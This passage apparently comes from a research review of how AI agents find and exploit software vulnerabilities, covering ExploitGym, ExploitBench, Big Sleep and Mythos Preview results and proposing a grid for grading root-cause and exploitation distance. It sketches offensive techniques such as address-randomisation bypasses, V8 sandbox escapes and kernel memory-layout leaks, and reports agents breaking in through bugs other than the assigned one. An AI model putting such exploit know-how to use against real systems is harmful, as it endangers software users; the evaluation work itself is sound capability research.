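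Both agents first turned the bug into a general ability to read and change the program's memory. In Azad's terms, this was the exploit strategy, and most of the scenarios' requirements concerned the exploit flow that followed. In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a particular text to a file. Heelan had removed QuickJS's file functions and enabled address randomisation, limits on where code pointers can lead, a protected copy of the return addresses, and a filter that prevented the program from opening a command line. GPT-5.2 made the program call seven existing functions in a row through a mechanism that normally runs when a program exits. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including the three runs alongside it.

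Heelan's results show that models from late 2025 could already find different ways to exploit the same bug as defences changed. But the bug was in QuickJS, which has at most a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox and is much less complex. In ExploitGym a few months later, most models that had exploited V8 could no longer do so once the defences were on.

### Known techniques and new chains

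The agents in ExploitGym got past the defences with known techniques. Some bypassed address randomisation by changing only part of an address or by guessing the few bits they didn't know. They escaped the V8 sandbox with two methods that other researchers had described in 2024. In the kernel, they changed settings stored as text or exploited small timing differences that reveal the memory layout. Wang and colleagues cite earlier public work for most of these methods.

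These would mostly be grades 1 and 2 on the scale for exploit steps. An escape that somebody had already used against V8 would be a 1 if the comparison set includes all public V8 exploits, because the agent only had to adapt it, but it could be a 3 if the set includes only the known exploit for one particular bug.

Heelan's agents did not find a new general way to defeat any of the defences either. They used known flaws and gaps, as human exploit developers usually do. Heelan calls the complete chains new but says this is true by definition, since nobody had exploited the bug before. GPT-5.2's solution to the hardest scenario was new to Heelan, who couldn't find a written example of it but would not be surprised if professional exploit developers or players of hacking contests already knew it. A grade of 3 for that step would be reasonable if the set contains only published techniques, but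 might not be if it also includes private ones.

The best evidence of a new method comes from CVE-2023-6702, one of the bugs in ExploitBench. Cheng and colleagues report that the public exploits for this V8 bug worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Reliability matters to attackers, who may have only one chance before somebody notices. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed the technique Mythos Preview used, but they "quickly dismissed" it "due to the complexity of the approach". Lee says there was no public information about this technique.

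At least two human experts had thought of the plan before the model carried it out, but they doubted it was practical. Carrying out a plan can therefore be harder than having the idea. If Lee's search of public sources was thorough, the model had no published account to copy, and at least one step deserves a grade of 3. The other steps may have been familiar, and an analyst would need the full chain to tell whether Mythos Preview changed one part of the existing exploit or most of it.

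A second case is harder to grade. According to Bugcrowd, the original reporters of CVE-2024-7965 had not managed to write an exploit that works on x86-64, the type of processor in most desktop computers and servers, and Mythos Preview was the first to do so. If the reporters had a working exploit for another type of processor, Mythos Preview may have needed a new method or may only have adapted theirs. Being the first exploit for x86-64 does not show that its method was new, since many of the Linux exploits that Jiang and colleagues studied needed only adjustment to work on a new kernel.

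### What the models may have remembered

A model could succeed on an old bug by remembering a published exploit. Lee and Brumley acknowledge this, since their bugs are public and have been written about, but they offer two kinds of evidence that recall did not explain their results. First, their grader changes the memory layout between rounds. In 615 runs, they found 429 submissions that contained a fixed address, either leaked or guessed, and none earned credit. Second, in the transcripts of runs that reliably reached tier 3, models read the patch, identified the faulty assumption in the code and built primitives from it instead of reproducing a known trigger.

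The first kind of evidence rules out only crude copying. A good public exploit finds addresses while it runs, because address randomisation requires it, so a model that remembered such an exploit could pass all three rounds. The transcripts are better evidence, but a model can reason through a problem while using an answer it partly remembers. Lee and Brumley also told the models that they had no prior knowledge of any vulnerability and should ignore details they thought they knew. These instructions may discourage copying, but they can't remove what a model learned in training. Lee and Brumley say they have not proved that memorisation was absent in every case.

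Wang and colleagues blocked web searches and told their AI judges to reject exploits that merely reproduced a public one. The judges could see what an agent did but not what the model had memorized. Experts who checked the judges' decisions looked at whether an exploit used the intended bug, not whether the model had memorized the exploit. Most ExploitGym tasks probably have no complete exploit for a model to memorize, but each task taken from kernelCTF has a published exploit and a detailed explanation.

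CVE-2024-0519 is stronger evidence against simple recall. Attackers had used this V8 bug, but no report of how it worked or trigger for it was public, according to the ExploitBench case studies in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41417* (2026). The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview reproduced the bug after researchers had failed to do so for more than a year. Lee checked the transcripts for cheating and compared the model's work to that of a "fairly competent" browser security researcher.

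Triggering this bug was the step at which people had failed. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded partly because it understood the root cause well enough to make the error occur. Its success is weaker evidence about whether the later steps used new exploitation techniques. The model did not have to discover the bug, because the patch was public, but it could not have taken the trigger from any known text.

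Bugs that became public after a model's training provide another check, because the model could not have remembered an exploit for them. Wang and colleagues describe one in Maglev, which a fuzzer reported in October 2025, after GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff. The five-line trigger was a poor starting point, since it crashed only a debug build of V8 and caused a harmless error message in the normal version. GPT-5.4 identified the cause of the bug and changed the trigger so that V8 read beyond the end of an object. It then became able to read any address, and finally to run a program of its choice. Address randomisation and the sandbox were off during this test. When Wang and colleagues switched these defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer run its own code.

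Such a check rules out that the model remembered the exploit, but not that it remembered the techniques. Lee and Brumley say models drew on their training for typical bug patterns and ways to build primitives, much as a human researcher draws on experience. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a 2026 blog post, likewise attributes the agents' skill to solutions from hacking contests, research papers and conference talks. Remembering techniques doesn't invalidate a test of exploitation, since grade 2 describes applying a remembered technique to an unfamiliar bug. It would invalidate a claim that the model had invented the technique. A search for precedents could support such a claim, but neither benchmark's score includes one.

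## What do AI agents do when they can choose or must find the bug?

An agent that can choose its bug, or has to find one, can move away from the seed in both root cause and exploitation method. Agents often do this, even in tests that tell them which bug to use. Few studies record how far they move. Most of those that record a starting point end once the agent triggers a crash, so they don't measure exploitation distance.

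### Breaking in through another bug

In ExploitGym, an agent proves a break-in by obtaining a secret called the "flag", which it can reach through any bug that lets it run unauthorised code. Wang and colleagues therefore report both the flags obtained and the successes with the intended bug. The results here are from runs with the main defences off.

| Model | Flags | Intended bug | Another route | Share with intended bug |
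|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 78% |

Across the seven models, 206 of 575 flags (36%) came from a route other than the intended bug. Counting all flags also narrows the gap between the two strongest models. GPT-5.5 had 76% as many successes as Mythos Preview with the intended bug, but 93% as many flags. Even the flag counts probably understate what the agents could do with a free choice of bug, because they were told to exploit the given one and may have spent much of their two hours on it before switching.

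Wang and colleagues read runs by hand and found two patterns. In the more common one, an agent studying the given bug noticed a stronger flaw nearby and switched to it. The new flaw might be on a neighbouring code path with weaker input checks, or it might offer a related primitive that makes the exploit more reliable. In Postcard, for example, an agent might start with the name field, notice that the greeting field has no length check either, and find that the second overflow reaches a more useful record.

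In the rarer pattern, an agent decided that the given bug was not exploitable under the test's conditions. It then looked for an entirely different bug, sometimes by auditing the source code and in a few cases by running a fuzzer.

Wang and colleagues take both patterns as evidence that agents can discover vulnerabilities independently. They also mention a less impressive explanation, that an agent may already know about flaws in an older version of a program. Such an agent would be using an N-day from memory, and its transcript might not show whether it remembered the flaw or discovered it.

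The paper gives no counts for the two patterns and does not list the other bugs with their root causes, so it is unclear how far those bugs were from the intended ones. "Nearby" describes only a bug's place in the code, so a neighbouring path with weaker checks could be a 1 on the root-cause scale if the same error is behind both paths, or a 2 if the programmers made a similar omission twice. A wider search could end at an unrelated bug, but an agent that has just worked on a missing length check may well look for another one. The 206 other routes could therefore be mostly near-copies or mostly unrelated flaws.

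Their exploitation distance is unknown too. Agents often switched because the other bug was easier to exploit, so they may have needed fewer new techniques, but nobody compared the exploits step by step. When Wang and colleagues turned the defences on, they reran only the successes with the intended bug, so there is no evidence on how many of the other exploits would still have worked.

Web applications show a similar effect. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested three agents on 40 flaws, either giving them a description of the flaw or having them find one themselves. The best success rates were 25% with the description and 13% without it. AutoGPT was an exception to this general pattern because, without a description, it could find and exploit easier flaws than those described. A description can thus hinder an agent by directing it to a hard target. The success rates do not show how the easier flaws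 were related to the intended ones, or whether the attacks on them used different methods.

### A yes-or-no measure of root-cause distance

Wang and colleagues used an AI agent as a judge to separate the two columns of successes. It reads the full record of a run, the exploit files, the original trigger and the description of the bug, then decides whether the exploit used the intended bug. In effect, this measures root-cause distance with only two values. "Yes" roughly means a distance of 0, and "no" covers nearly everything else, from a missing check in the next function to an unrelated error in another part of the program.

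The experts who checked the judge asked whether the exploit triggered the intended code path. Grade 1, the same error reached by another path, could get a "yes" or a "no" depending on how strict the expert was. A "no" can also mean that the agent copied a public exploit for the intended bug, but this was presumably rare, since Wang and colleagues describe all the rejected flags of the two strongest models (69 and 90) as unintended paths.

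Two of the authors labelled 59 runs independently and settled their disagreements. They dropped one run that both had marked as unsure, which left 30 labelled "yes" and 28 labelled "no". A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Since two raters will sometimes agree by luck, Wang and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

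Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if both raters assigned their answers at random but kept the same totals. For the Claude judge, p_o is 56/58, or 0.966. It answered "yes" 32 times and the experts 30 times, so p_e is (32 × 30 + 26 × 28) / 58², or 0.502. This gives a kappa of 0.931. The GPT-5.5 judge has a kappa of 1.00, the highest possible value.

The Claude judge accepted exploits for unrelated bugs as exploits for the intended one in 2 of the sample's 28 unrelated cases, and made no other mistakes. It was the only judge for the runs of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. If it missed the same proportion of unrelated exploits among Mythos Preview's flags, about five of the 157 successes belong with the 69 flags from unrelated bugs. Two mistakes are too few for a reliable estimate, but even three times that error rate would leave Mythos Preview ahead of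 GPT-5.5 on the intended bugs.

Both judges scored the 313 flags from the other five models. They agreed on 294 (93.9%), and people decided the remaining 19. The judges disagreed on 6% of these flags but only 3% of the runs in the validation sample (two of 58), so the full set may contain more borderline cases. Those might include bugs that share part of their root cause with the intended one, which are hard to classify with a yes-or-no question.

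The agreement is good evidence that an AI judge can answer "same bug or not?" about as well as an expert. It is weaker evidence that a judge could use a six-grade scale, where even careful people may disagree.

### Searches that start from a known bug

A variant search at least has a recorded starting point. Big Sleep, a joint project of Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind, produced an early example in 2024. Its researchers thought variant analysis suited the models of the time better than open-ended search, because the model starts with a known bug and the concrete theory that a similar one probably exists somewhere (Google Project Zero, 2024).

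The agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, received recent nontrivial changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine. Each change came with its description, and the agent looked for related problems in the current code. One change concerned how SQLite handles conditions in a query. The agent suspected a fault in that area but described it only vaguely. When the test supplied with the change would not run, the agent built a different one and crashed SQLite through another bug. A field that normally holds a column number can also hold −1 as a special marker, but one function treated the marker as an ordinary number and could therefore write to memory before the start of a buffer.

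The researchers call this bug "only loosely related" to the change that led to it, and say that people searching for variants often find such bugs too. The agent guessed that the older code had matched parts of a query to the wrong positions. If the agent was right, both errors involve a wrong index and a 4 on the root-cause scale is defensible. Otherwise the bugs may be unrelated. The seed may not even have been a vulnerability, since the researchers selected recent changes and not just security fixes. An agent can evidently start from a seed and find a bug that isn't a variant of it.

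The exploitation distance is unknown because nobody built an exploit. The agent's copy of SQLite had extra internal checks, and one of them stopped the program before it could damage any memory. Without that check, the bad write would damage a pointer, and the researchers thought an attacker could probably exploit this. SQLite's developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, before it reached an official release. The researchers also ran a conventional fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time, and it didn't find the bug. Even so, they thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as good as their agent at finding vulnerabilities.

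In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Big Sleep and Google's threat intelligence group had identified another SQLite vulnerability, which only attackers knew about and were about to use. Techzine reports that the threat analysts had seen signs that an attack was being prepared but could not identify the root cause, and that Big Sleep then found it. The bug was an integer overflow that let an attacker read outside an array. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, Google refused to give details of how it stopped the attack. The public information gives the type of error but not the bug's distance from earlier SQLite bugs. The attackers may have had a working exploit, in which case they are among the few people who could compare it with older exploits.

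By 2026, such searches had become routine at Google. *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep, one of the company's AI tools, found bugs in V8 and in Chrome's graphics code during 2025. Big Sleep and another AI tool, CodeMender, now examine Chrome's code changes every 24 hours. In May 2026, this process blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached users. The Chrome team also built its own search tool around Gemini and later gave it a knowledge base with every known Chrome vulnerability and the code's full history. An early version of the tool found a bug more than 13 years old that could help an attacker escape the browser's sandbox and read local files.

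With such a knowledge base, every old Chrome bug is a possible seed. This probably helps the search, but it makes the results harder to classify than AFuzz's, which list each bug with one seed. Chrome's developers fixed 1,072 security bugs in versions 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. Google does not say how many were variants of older bugs, or how many anyone tried to exploit. A breakdown of these bugs by root-cause distance would cover far more bugs than Google's earlier count of 41 zero-days.

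### Known mistakes in new code

Testers can also set the root-cause distance themselves by putting a known flaw into new code. Suppose they remove a length check from an invented program for party invitations, so that it repeats Postcard's mistake. The root-cause distance from Postcard's bug is then 3, the value for the same mistake in another product. A model may remember the report about Postcard, but it still has to find the mistake in the new program. Planting the flaw would not determine the exploitation distance, which depends on what follows the overflowing field in memory and which defences the new program has.

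In this design, an inserted flaw may stand out from the code around it, for example if the neighbouring functions all have the check that the testers removed. An agent might then notice the inconsistency without recognising the known mistake, and its score would overestimate how well it finds natural variants.

Google's security company Mandiant wrote deliberately vulnerable programs to test its bug-finding agents. It avoided public collections of vulnerabilities in case a model recalled the answers from its training, according to Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026). Invented programs reduce that problem, but they control root-cause distance only if their writers also record which known mistake each flaw repeats.

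On real code, the same agents found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days during an investigation of stolen company software. They look separately for access-control mistakes and for dangerous data flows, such as those behind SQL injection. Mandiant's consultants then reproduce each exploit by hand. Because people do at least part of the exploitation, the count is evidence about finding bugs. It includes no comparison with earlier flaws or attacks.

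### Finding and exploiting in one task

Anthropic had Mythos Preview search for zero-days and then build exploits for them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the model as "strikingly capable" at computer security. In a later post, Cheng and colleagues call this kind of evaluation qualitative, useful for showing what a model can do but less precise than a benchmark. They were most concerned that Mythos Preview could both turn vulnerabilities into exploit primitives and combine those primitives into complete attacks.

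Penligent, a security vendor whose blog summarises Anthropic's results, reports that Opus 4.6 produced a working Firefox exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times on the same kind of task, and in 29 more attempts it gained control of registers, the processor's small internal stores. Anthropic called Opus 4.6's exploits "crude" because they worked only in a test environment without Firefox's sandbox and some other defences. If the later test used the same environment, the 181 exploits would not have been enough to take over a normal Firefox installation either.

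The figure of 181 is a count of successful attempts, so it doesn't establish how many different bugs Mythos Preview exploited. The successes could well be concentrated on a few bugs, because an agent that can choose among several has good reason to return to the easiest. If most of the 181 exploits use one or two bugs, they show that the model can reliably exploit those bugs, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a different root cause.

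Clustering would also affect the exploitation distance. The first exploit for a bug may contain an unprecedented step, and the next 50 may repeat it. They can all look equally new if the model starts afresh each time and the grader compares them only with public exploits. To distinguish repeated success from a wide range of exploits, a grader would need to count the distinct bugs and the distinct methods used on each. The Firefox task also began with bugs that Claude had already discovered, so its success rate mainly measures exploitation.

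Another result in Penligent's summary is closer to a test of both skills. On an internal benchmark modelled on OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, Mythos Preview gained full control over which code the program ran next on ten fully patched targets. These targets had no known bugs to reuse, so the model presumably had to find new ones. The count doesn't measure either distance, because some of the new bugs may be near-copies of old ones, and the model may have used familiar techniques to gain control.

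*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) describes tests on already patched bugs in Firefox and the Windows kernel that were disclosed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had its first exploit for a Windows kernel bug within 31 minutes. That is fast, and ExploitGym does not cover the Windows kernel, but the model again started from a known bug, and the time does not show how much of the exploit was new.

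Cheng and colleagues also report results on SCONE-bench, in which a model has to find a vulnerability in a smart contract and steal the contract's funds in a simulation. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. The updated version has 12 contracts whose real exploits became public after the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. With eight attempts at each contract, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12. It took $35 million in simulated money, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

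Real attackers had exploited all these contracts, so a grader could check whether the model found the same flaw and used the same method. But the score records only the money taken, so exploiting a near-copy of an old flaw in a contract that holds a lot of money scores higher than a new kind of attack on one that holds little. Anthropic found that exploit revenue from its newer models doubled every 0.7 months. That growth may reflect better searching, better exploitation or success against a few large contracts, and it can't be converted into either distance.

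One company, Nebusec, has published a new bug and its exploit in enough detail for a rough grade. In *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026), Nebusec says its AI system found CVE-2026-23274 in netfilter, the part of the Linux kernel that filters network traffic. It describes the system as a pipeline that discovers bugs, checks triggers and generates exploits, and claims more than 300 Linux bugs and over $100,000 in rewards. The account gives the reward for this bug as $10,500 in the title and $10,050 in the text.

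Netfilter has an older and a newer way to set up a certain kind of timer. The newer code checks that an existing timer is of the right type before reusing it. The older code does not, so it can use part of the timer's memory that the kernel never initialised. The developers added the check together with the newer code, and Nebusec names no earlier vulnerability as a seed. The root-cause distance is therefore undefined until somebody chooses a seed. If the check had been a fix for an earlier vulnerability, this would look like an incomplete patch, with a grade of 1 or 2.

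The exploit is easier to grade. It first finds the kernel's position in memory through a timing difference, a familiar way around address randomisation. It then fills the uninitialised memory with chosen data to control which function the kernel calls. The next step uses a technique that Nebusec credits to two other researchers, who had used it on a different Linux bug. Compared with all public kernel exploits, these steps would mostly be grade 1. The usual final steps did not work because the kernel called the function while in a restricted state for handling urgent tasks, so Nebusec handed the final work to another processor core. That step might be anything from grade 1 to grade 3, depending on whether a search for precedents finds the same method.

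It is unclear how much of this the AI did. Nebusec credits its pipeline with discovering the bug but writes "we exploited this vulnerability", and does not say which steps the pipeline devised. A kernelCTF reward is good evidence that an exploit works, since Google checks the result, but it is not evidence of who wrote the exploit. The exploitation distance could reflect the work of the model, Nebusec's researchers or both.

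## How can one evaluation score both distances?

No published evaluation seems to grade both distances on the same tasks. ExploitGym and ExploitBench give agents the bug and measure what they do with it, while AFuzz records the seed behind each bug but does not go beyond triggering it. *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) rates AI systems separately on discovering vulnerabilities, validating them, writing patches and checking patches. Its ratings cover how much of the work a person still does and how many results are correct. It does not compare bugs or exploits with earlier ones, and it accepts either a trigger or a working exploit as validation.

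The closest precedent is kernelCTF, where Google rewards new bugs and new techniques separately. But participants choose their own bugs, and Google decides at its discretion whether a technique is new. The design below combines kernelCTF's separation of bug and technique with methods from AI benchmarks. Nobody seems to have run the complete design.

### A grid of tasks

Each task has a program with a target bug, which the agent must find and exploit. It also has a seed vulnerability with a known exploit, a fixed set of defences, and a fixed goal such as running unauthorised code. Graders place the target bug on the six-grade scale for root causes and each step of its exploit on the four-grade scale for steps. They do this before any model runs, because graders who knew the results might call a task "far" just because every model had failed it.

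The steps come from a reference exploit that a person wrote for the target bug. The task's exploitation level can be the highest grade among the steps, so a chain with grades 1, 3, 0, 0, 0 is at level 3. This avoids deciding how many points each grade is worth, but it doesn't distinguish one new step from several, so the testers should also publish the full list of grades.

The smallest useful grid divides each distance into near and far. Root causes of grades 0 to 3 repeat the seed's mistake and count as near, while grades 4 and 5 count as far. An exploit is near if every step is grade 0 or 1, and far if any step is grade 2 or 3. For example, Postcard's greeting field is near in root cause, but its exploit becomes far when the overflow reaches only the picture size.

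Testers can fill some cells deliberately by planting a known mistake in new code to set the root-cause distance, or by switching defences on or off for the same bug to change the exploitation distance. Wang and colleagues made each defence in ExploitGym a separate switch, so a tester could turn on the V8 sandbox without address randomisation. Each change requires a new reference exploit and a new grade, because the grade applies to the bug and its defences together.

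### Four information conditions

In every condition, the agent receives the program and the goal but not the target bug. It also receives the seed bug, the seed's exploit, both or neither. These invented success rates show how to read the results:

| | Without the seed's exploit | With the seed's exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the seed bug | 10% | 14% |
| With the seed bug | 30% | 50% |

Knowing the seed bug adds 20 percentage points when the agent has no exploit. This gain mainly measures how much a known mistake helps the search, although understanding the seed may also help with exploitation. The exploit adds only 4 points for an agent that does not know the seed bug, but 20 for one that does. The 16-point difference between those gains is the interaction, and it means that in this example an old exploit is useful mainly to an agent that also knows what kind of bug to look for.

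The contrasts also help check the grades. If the seed's exploit helps as much on tasks graded far in exploitation as on tasks graded near, the graders may have misjudged how much of the exploit carries over. If it helps on neither, the agent may already know the techniques or be unable to use them.

Providing the exploit without the seed bug is difficult because an exploit normally contains the trigger. The testers would have to cut the exploit after its first primitive and provide only the later steps, which Azad calls the exploit flow. Google's documentation rules for kernelCTF make this easier because they separate trigger code from exploit code. Wang and colleagues did the opposite for ExploitGym's kernelCTF tasks, having people and an AI agent reduce each full exploit to a minimal trigger. Even without the trigger, the later steps will still contain some information about the seed bug,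 possibly including which objects it could corrupt.

AI benchmarks already vary what an agent knows about the target bug. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) asks agents to write triggers for 1,507 known vulnerabilities at four levels of information. Level 0 provides only the vulnerable code. Level 1 adds a description of the bug, level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code. The four conditions above use the same method but vary the information about an older bug rather than the target.

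It is also useful to include a run in which the agent is given the target bug. *AgentXploit* (2026) has an "exploit-only" mode that does this, as well as modes for analysis and for the complete attack. All three use the same code, time limit and external check, so they differ mainly in what the agent is told.

### Separating the search from the exploit

An agent succeeds on a task if it finds the target bug and then exploits it:

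P(success) = P(find) × P(exploit | found)

The last term is the probability that the agent exploits the bug, given that it has found it. An agent that finds the target bug in 60 of 100 attempts and exploits it in 15 of those 60 has a success rate of 0.60 × 0.25, or 15%. The equation holds only if success requires the target bug. When an agent breaks in through another bug, as agents did for 36% of the flags in ExploitGym, testers should count the attempt separately and grade that bug's distance from the seed.

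*AgentCyberRange* (2026) illustrates why the two factors matter. Most agents did much better at attacking websites once they knew the vulnerable addresses, which suggests that their main difficulty was finding the target.

P(exploit | found) covers only the bugs that an agent found, and these may be easier to exploit than the rest. An exploit-only run on every task, in which testers give the agent the bug, avoids this selection. If agents exploit half the bugs they find but only a quarter of those they are given, the bugs they find are probably easier to exploit, or the agents learned something useful for the exploit during the search.

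ExploitBench reports a conditional rate that is inflated by selection. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview's probability of moving from control inside the V8 sandbox (tier 3) to access outside it (tier 2) is "essentially 1". But they describe only the 21 bugs on which it reached tier 2 or higher, which almost guarantees that result. Mythos Preview reached tier 3 on 35 bugs, so the rate per bug is 21/35, or 60%. Counting individual runs, 99 reached tier 3 and 41 reached tier 2, a rate of 41% if every run that reached tier 2 also reached tier 3.

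### Two models with the same total

Suppose two models attempt a grid with 50 tasks in each cell, all in the same information condition. The numbers are invented.

| Root cause | Exploit | Model A found | Model A exploited | Model B found | Model B exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Near | Far | 40 | 4 | 40 | 20 |
| Far | Near | 40 | 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Far | Far | 40 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
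| Total | | 160 | 48 | 96 | 48 |

Both models succeed on 48 of 200 tasks, or 24%. Model A finds 80% of the bugs at either root-cause distance. It exploits half of the bugs it finds when the exploit is near and a tenth when the exploit is far. Model B finds 80% of the bugs with a near root cause and 16% of those with a far one. It exploits half of the bugs it finds at every combination of the two distances.

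The equal totals depend on the mix of tasks. If the testers had used 75 tasks that were far in root cause and near in exploitation, and 25 of the opposite kind, the same success rates would give model A 56 successes and model B 40. With the mix reversed, model B would score higher. A benchmark that doesn't report how many tasks it has in each cell can therefore favour one kind of model by accident.

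A logistic regression summarises such a grid. It models the log-odds of success, where p is the probability of success:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂X + β₃RX

R is 0 for a near root cause and 1 for a far one, and X is coded the same way for the exploit. β₁ is the effect of a far root cause when the exploit is near, and β₂ is the effect of a far exploit when the root cause is near. β₃ is the interaction, which is negative if a far root cause and a far exploit together are harder than the two separate effects combined.

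For model A, β₁ is 0 and β₂ is about −2.04, so a far exploit cuts the odds of success by 87%. For model B, the two values are swapped. β₃ is 0 for both models.

An interaction in this regression does not prove that the two skills depend on each other. Suppose a third model finds 80% of bugs with near root causes and 40% of those with far ones. It then exploits 50% of the bugs it finds when the exploitation distance is near and 10% when it is far, regardless of the root cause. Its success rates are 40% (both near), 20% (only root cause far), 8% (only exploitation far) and 4% (both far). The two stages are independent, but β₃ is about 0.25 because multiplying probabilities is not the same as adding log-odds. Fitting one regression to whether the agent found the bug and another to whether it exploited a bug it was given is safer.

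If a distance has more than two levels, each level should have its own coefficient, since the steps between levels are not equal. The analysis also has to account for repeated use of the same bug or seed, because four runs on one task provide less information than one run on each of four tasks.

The number of tasks limits how fine the grid can be. Model A succeeds on 40% of one kind of task and 8% of another, a difference of 32 points. With 50 tasks per cell, this difference has a standard error of about 8 points. With 10 tasks per cell, the standard error would be about 18 points, and chance could plausibly explain the whole difference.

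A full grid of six root-cause grades and four exploitation levels has 24 cells. With 50 tasks per cell and four information conditions, it would need 4,800 runs per model. If each run cost $204, the average for Mythos Preview in ExploitBench, the total would be almost $1 million. The two-by-two grid would need 800 runs and cost about $163,000, not including the cost of writing the reference exploits.

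### Empty cells and missing exploits

Root-cause distance and exploitation distance are correlated in real software, so a random sample of bugs would include almost no examples of some combinations of the two, and their effects would be hard to separate. In an ordinary linear regression, a correlation of r between two predictors multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1 / (1 − r²), and logistic regression has a similar problem. A correlation of 0.9 gives a factor of 5.3, so the testers would need about five times as many tasks to get the same precision as with uncorrelated distances.

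Evaluators can reduce the correlation between the two distances by choosing equal numbers of tasks for each cell of the grid and by using planted bugs and switchable defences. If a cell remains empty, they should report it as empty rather than use the regression to guess its result. Results from a balanced grid also need reweighting before anyone applies them to real software, where some combinations of distances are more common than others.

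Failed runs leave no complete exploit to grade. If testers graded only the exploits that models produced, a model that failed every hard task would appear to use only familiar methods, when it may have tried new ones without success. Grading the reference exploit beforehand gives every task a value, whether or not a model solves it. ExploitBench checks each capability separately, which shows how far a failed run got. A tester could write similar checks for each step of a reference exploit.

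The reference exploit gives only an upper limit on the distance a task requires, because an agent may find an easier route. The testers should therefore record the distance of each successful exploit as well as the task's grade. If several agents solve a "far" task with familiar methods, the person who wrote the reference exploit probably missed a simpler solution. The testers should still use the original grade in the main analysis, because correcting only the tasks that agents solved would make the results look more orderly than they are.

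Some bugs may be impossible to exploit, which makes a failure uninformative. Across all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, including longer runs, models solved 239 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Nobody knows how many of the other 659 can be solved. Mythos Preview's 157 successes in two hours are 17% of all tasks and 66% of the 239. The 17% figure may count impossible tasks in its denominator, while the 66% figure leaves out every task that was possible but too hard for the models.

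The main grid should contain only bugs with a reference exploit that works under the same defences. This excludes bugs that no person has exploited, which are some of the best places to look for new methods. Lee and Brumley describe cases in which Mythos Preview achieved much more than experienced exploit researchers expected to be possible. Testers could keep such bugs as open tasks and report each success individually, without calculating a success rate.

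### Memory, dates and limits

If a model has memorized the target bug, a task may be easy even when the target is far from the seed. An old seed is also a problem for this design. If the seed and its exploit have been public for years, an agent in the "neither" condition may have memorized both, even when the target bug is new. This would make the information in the other conditions look less useful than it is. A true "neither" condition requires a seed that was published after the cutoff or never published.

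One check for contamination is to compare a model's results on bugs from before and after its training cutoff. Wang, Shi and colleagues added 139 newer bugs to CyberGym partly for this purpose and report no strong effect of contamination. But the newest bug dates from April 2025, so a model with a later cutoff may have seen all of them.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, avoid the problem by testing models on nonpublic vulnerabilities in five software environments. They had privately disclosed some of these bugs, which remained unpatched during the test. This strongly guards against models remembering the target, but not against them remembering techniques. The testers would also need to search for publicly known bugs related to each private one before they could grade its distance.

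Testers can also disguise known bugs. *RustMizan* (2026) automatically changes vulnerable Rust code and logs the agents' reasoning, which may show a model recalling a vulnerability's CVE number. Such changes make exact recall harder but preserve the root cause, so the disguised bug stays the same distance from its seed. A model that recognises the bug without naming it in its written reasoning would still pass a check of the logs.

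Exploitation grades also need dates because new techniques soon become public. Google's *kCTF VRP Setup*, a guide to its earlier Linux programme, requires anyone who receives the bonus for a new technique to document it publicly within a month. A step could therefore be grade 3 in May and grade 1 in July. To claim that a model invented a technique, testers must compare it with everything public when the model's training ended, plus anything the agent could look up during the run. To claim that defenders have never seen the technique, they should compare it with everything known up to the day of the test. Testers can keep both grades, but they should not replace the grade for invention with the grade for novelty to defenders.

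Different defences can distort the comparison too. Suppose every task with a near root cause has the V8 sandbox off and every task with a far one has it on. The sandbox's effect would then look like a large effect of root-cause distance. Testers can avoid this by using the same defences within a comparison or by running each bug with several sets of defences. They also have to check that the agent can still reach the bug under each set.

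Time limits cause a similar problem. Tasks at a greater distance probably take longer, so a short limit can make distance look like a barrier when the agent only needed more time. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%.

Lee and Brumley prefer to limit turns rather than time because a provider's speed has little to do with the model's skill. In ExploitBench, the number of turns that models needed to reach the same tier mostly differed by less than a factor of two, while the time they took differed by more than a factor of ten. The amount of work in a turn also varies, since average output per turn differed about threefold. The best remedy is to record when each success occurs and plot the share of solved tasks against both time and turns. Runs that reach the limit should count as unfinished, separately from runs in which the agent gave up.

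### Agreement between graders

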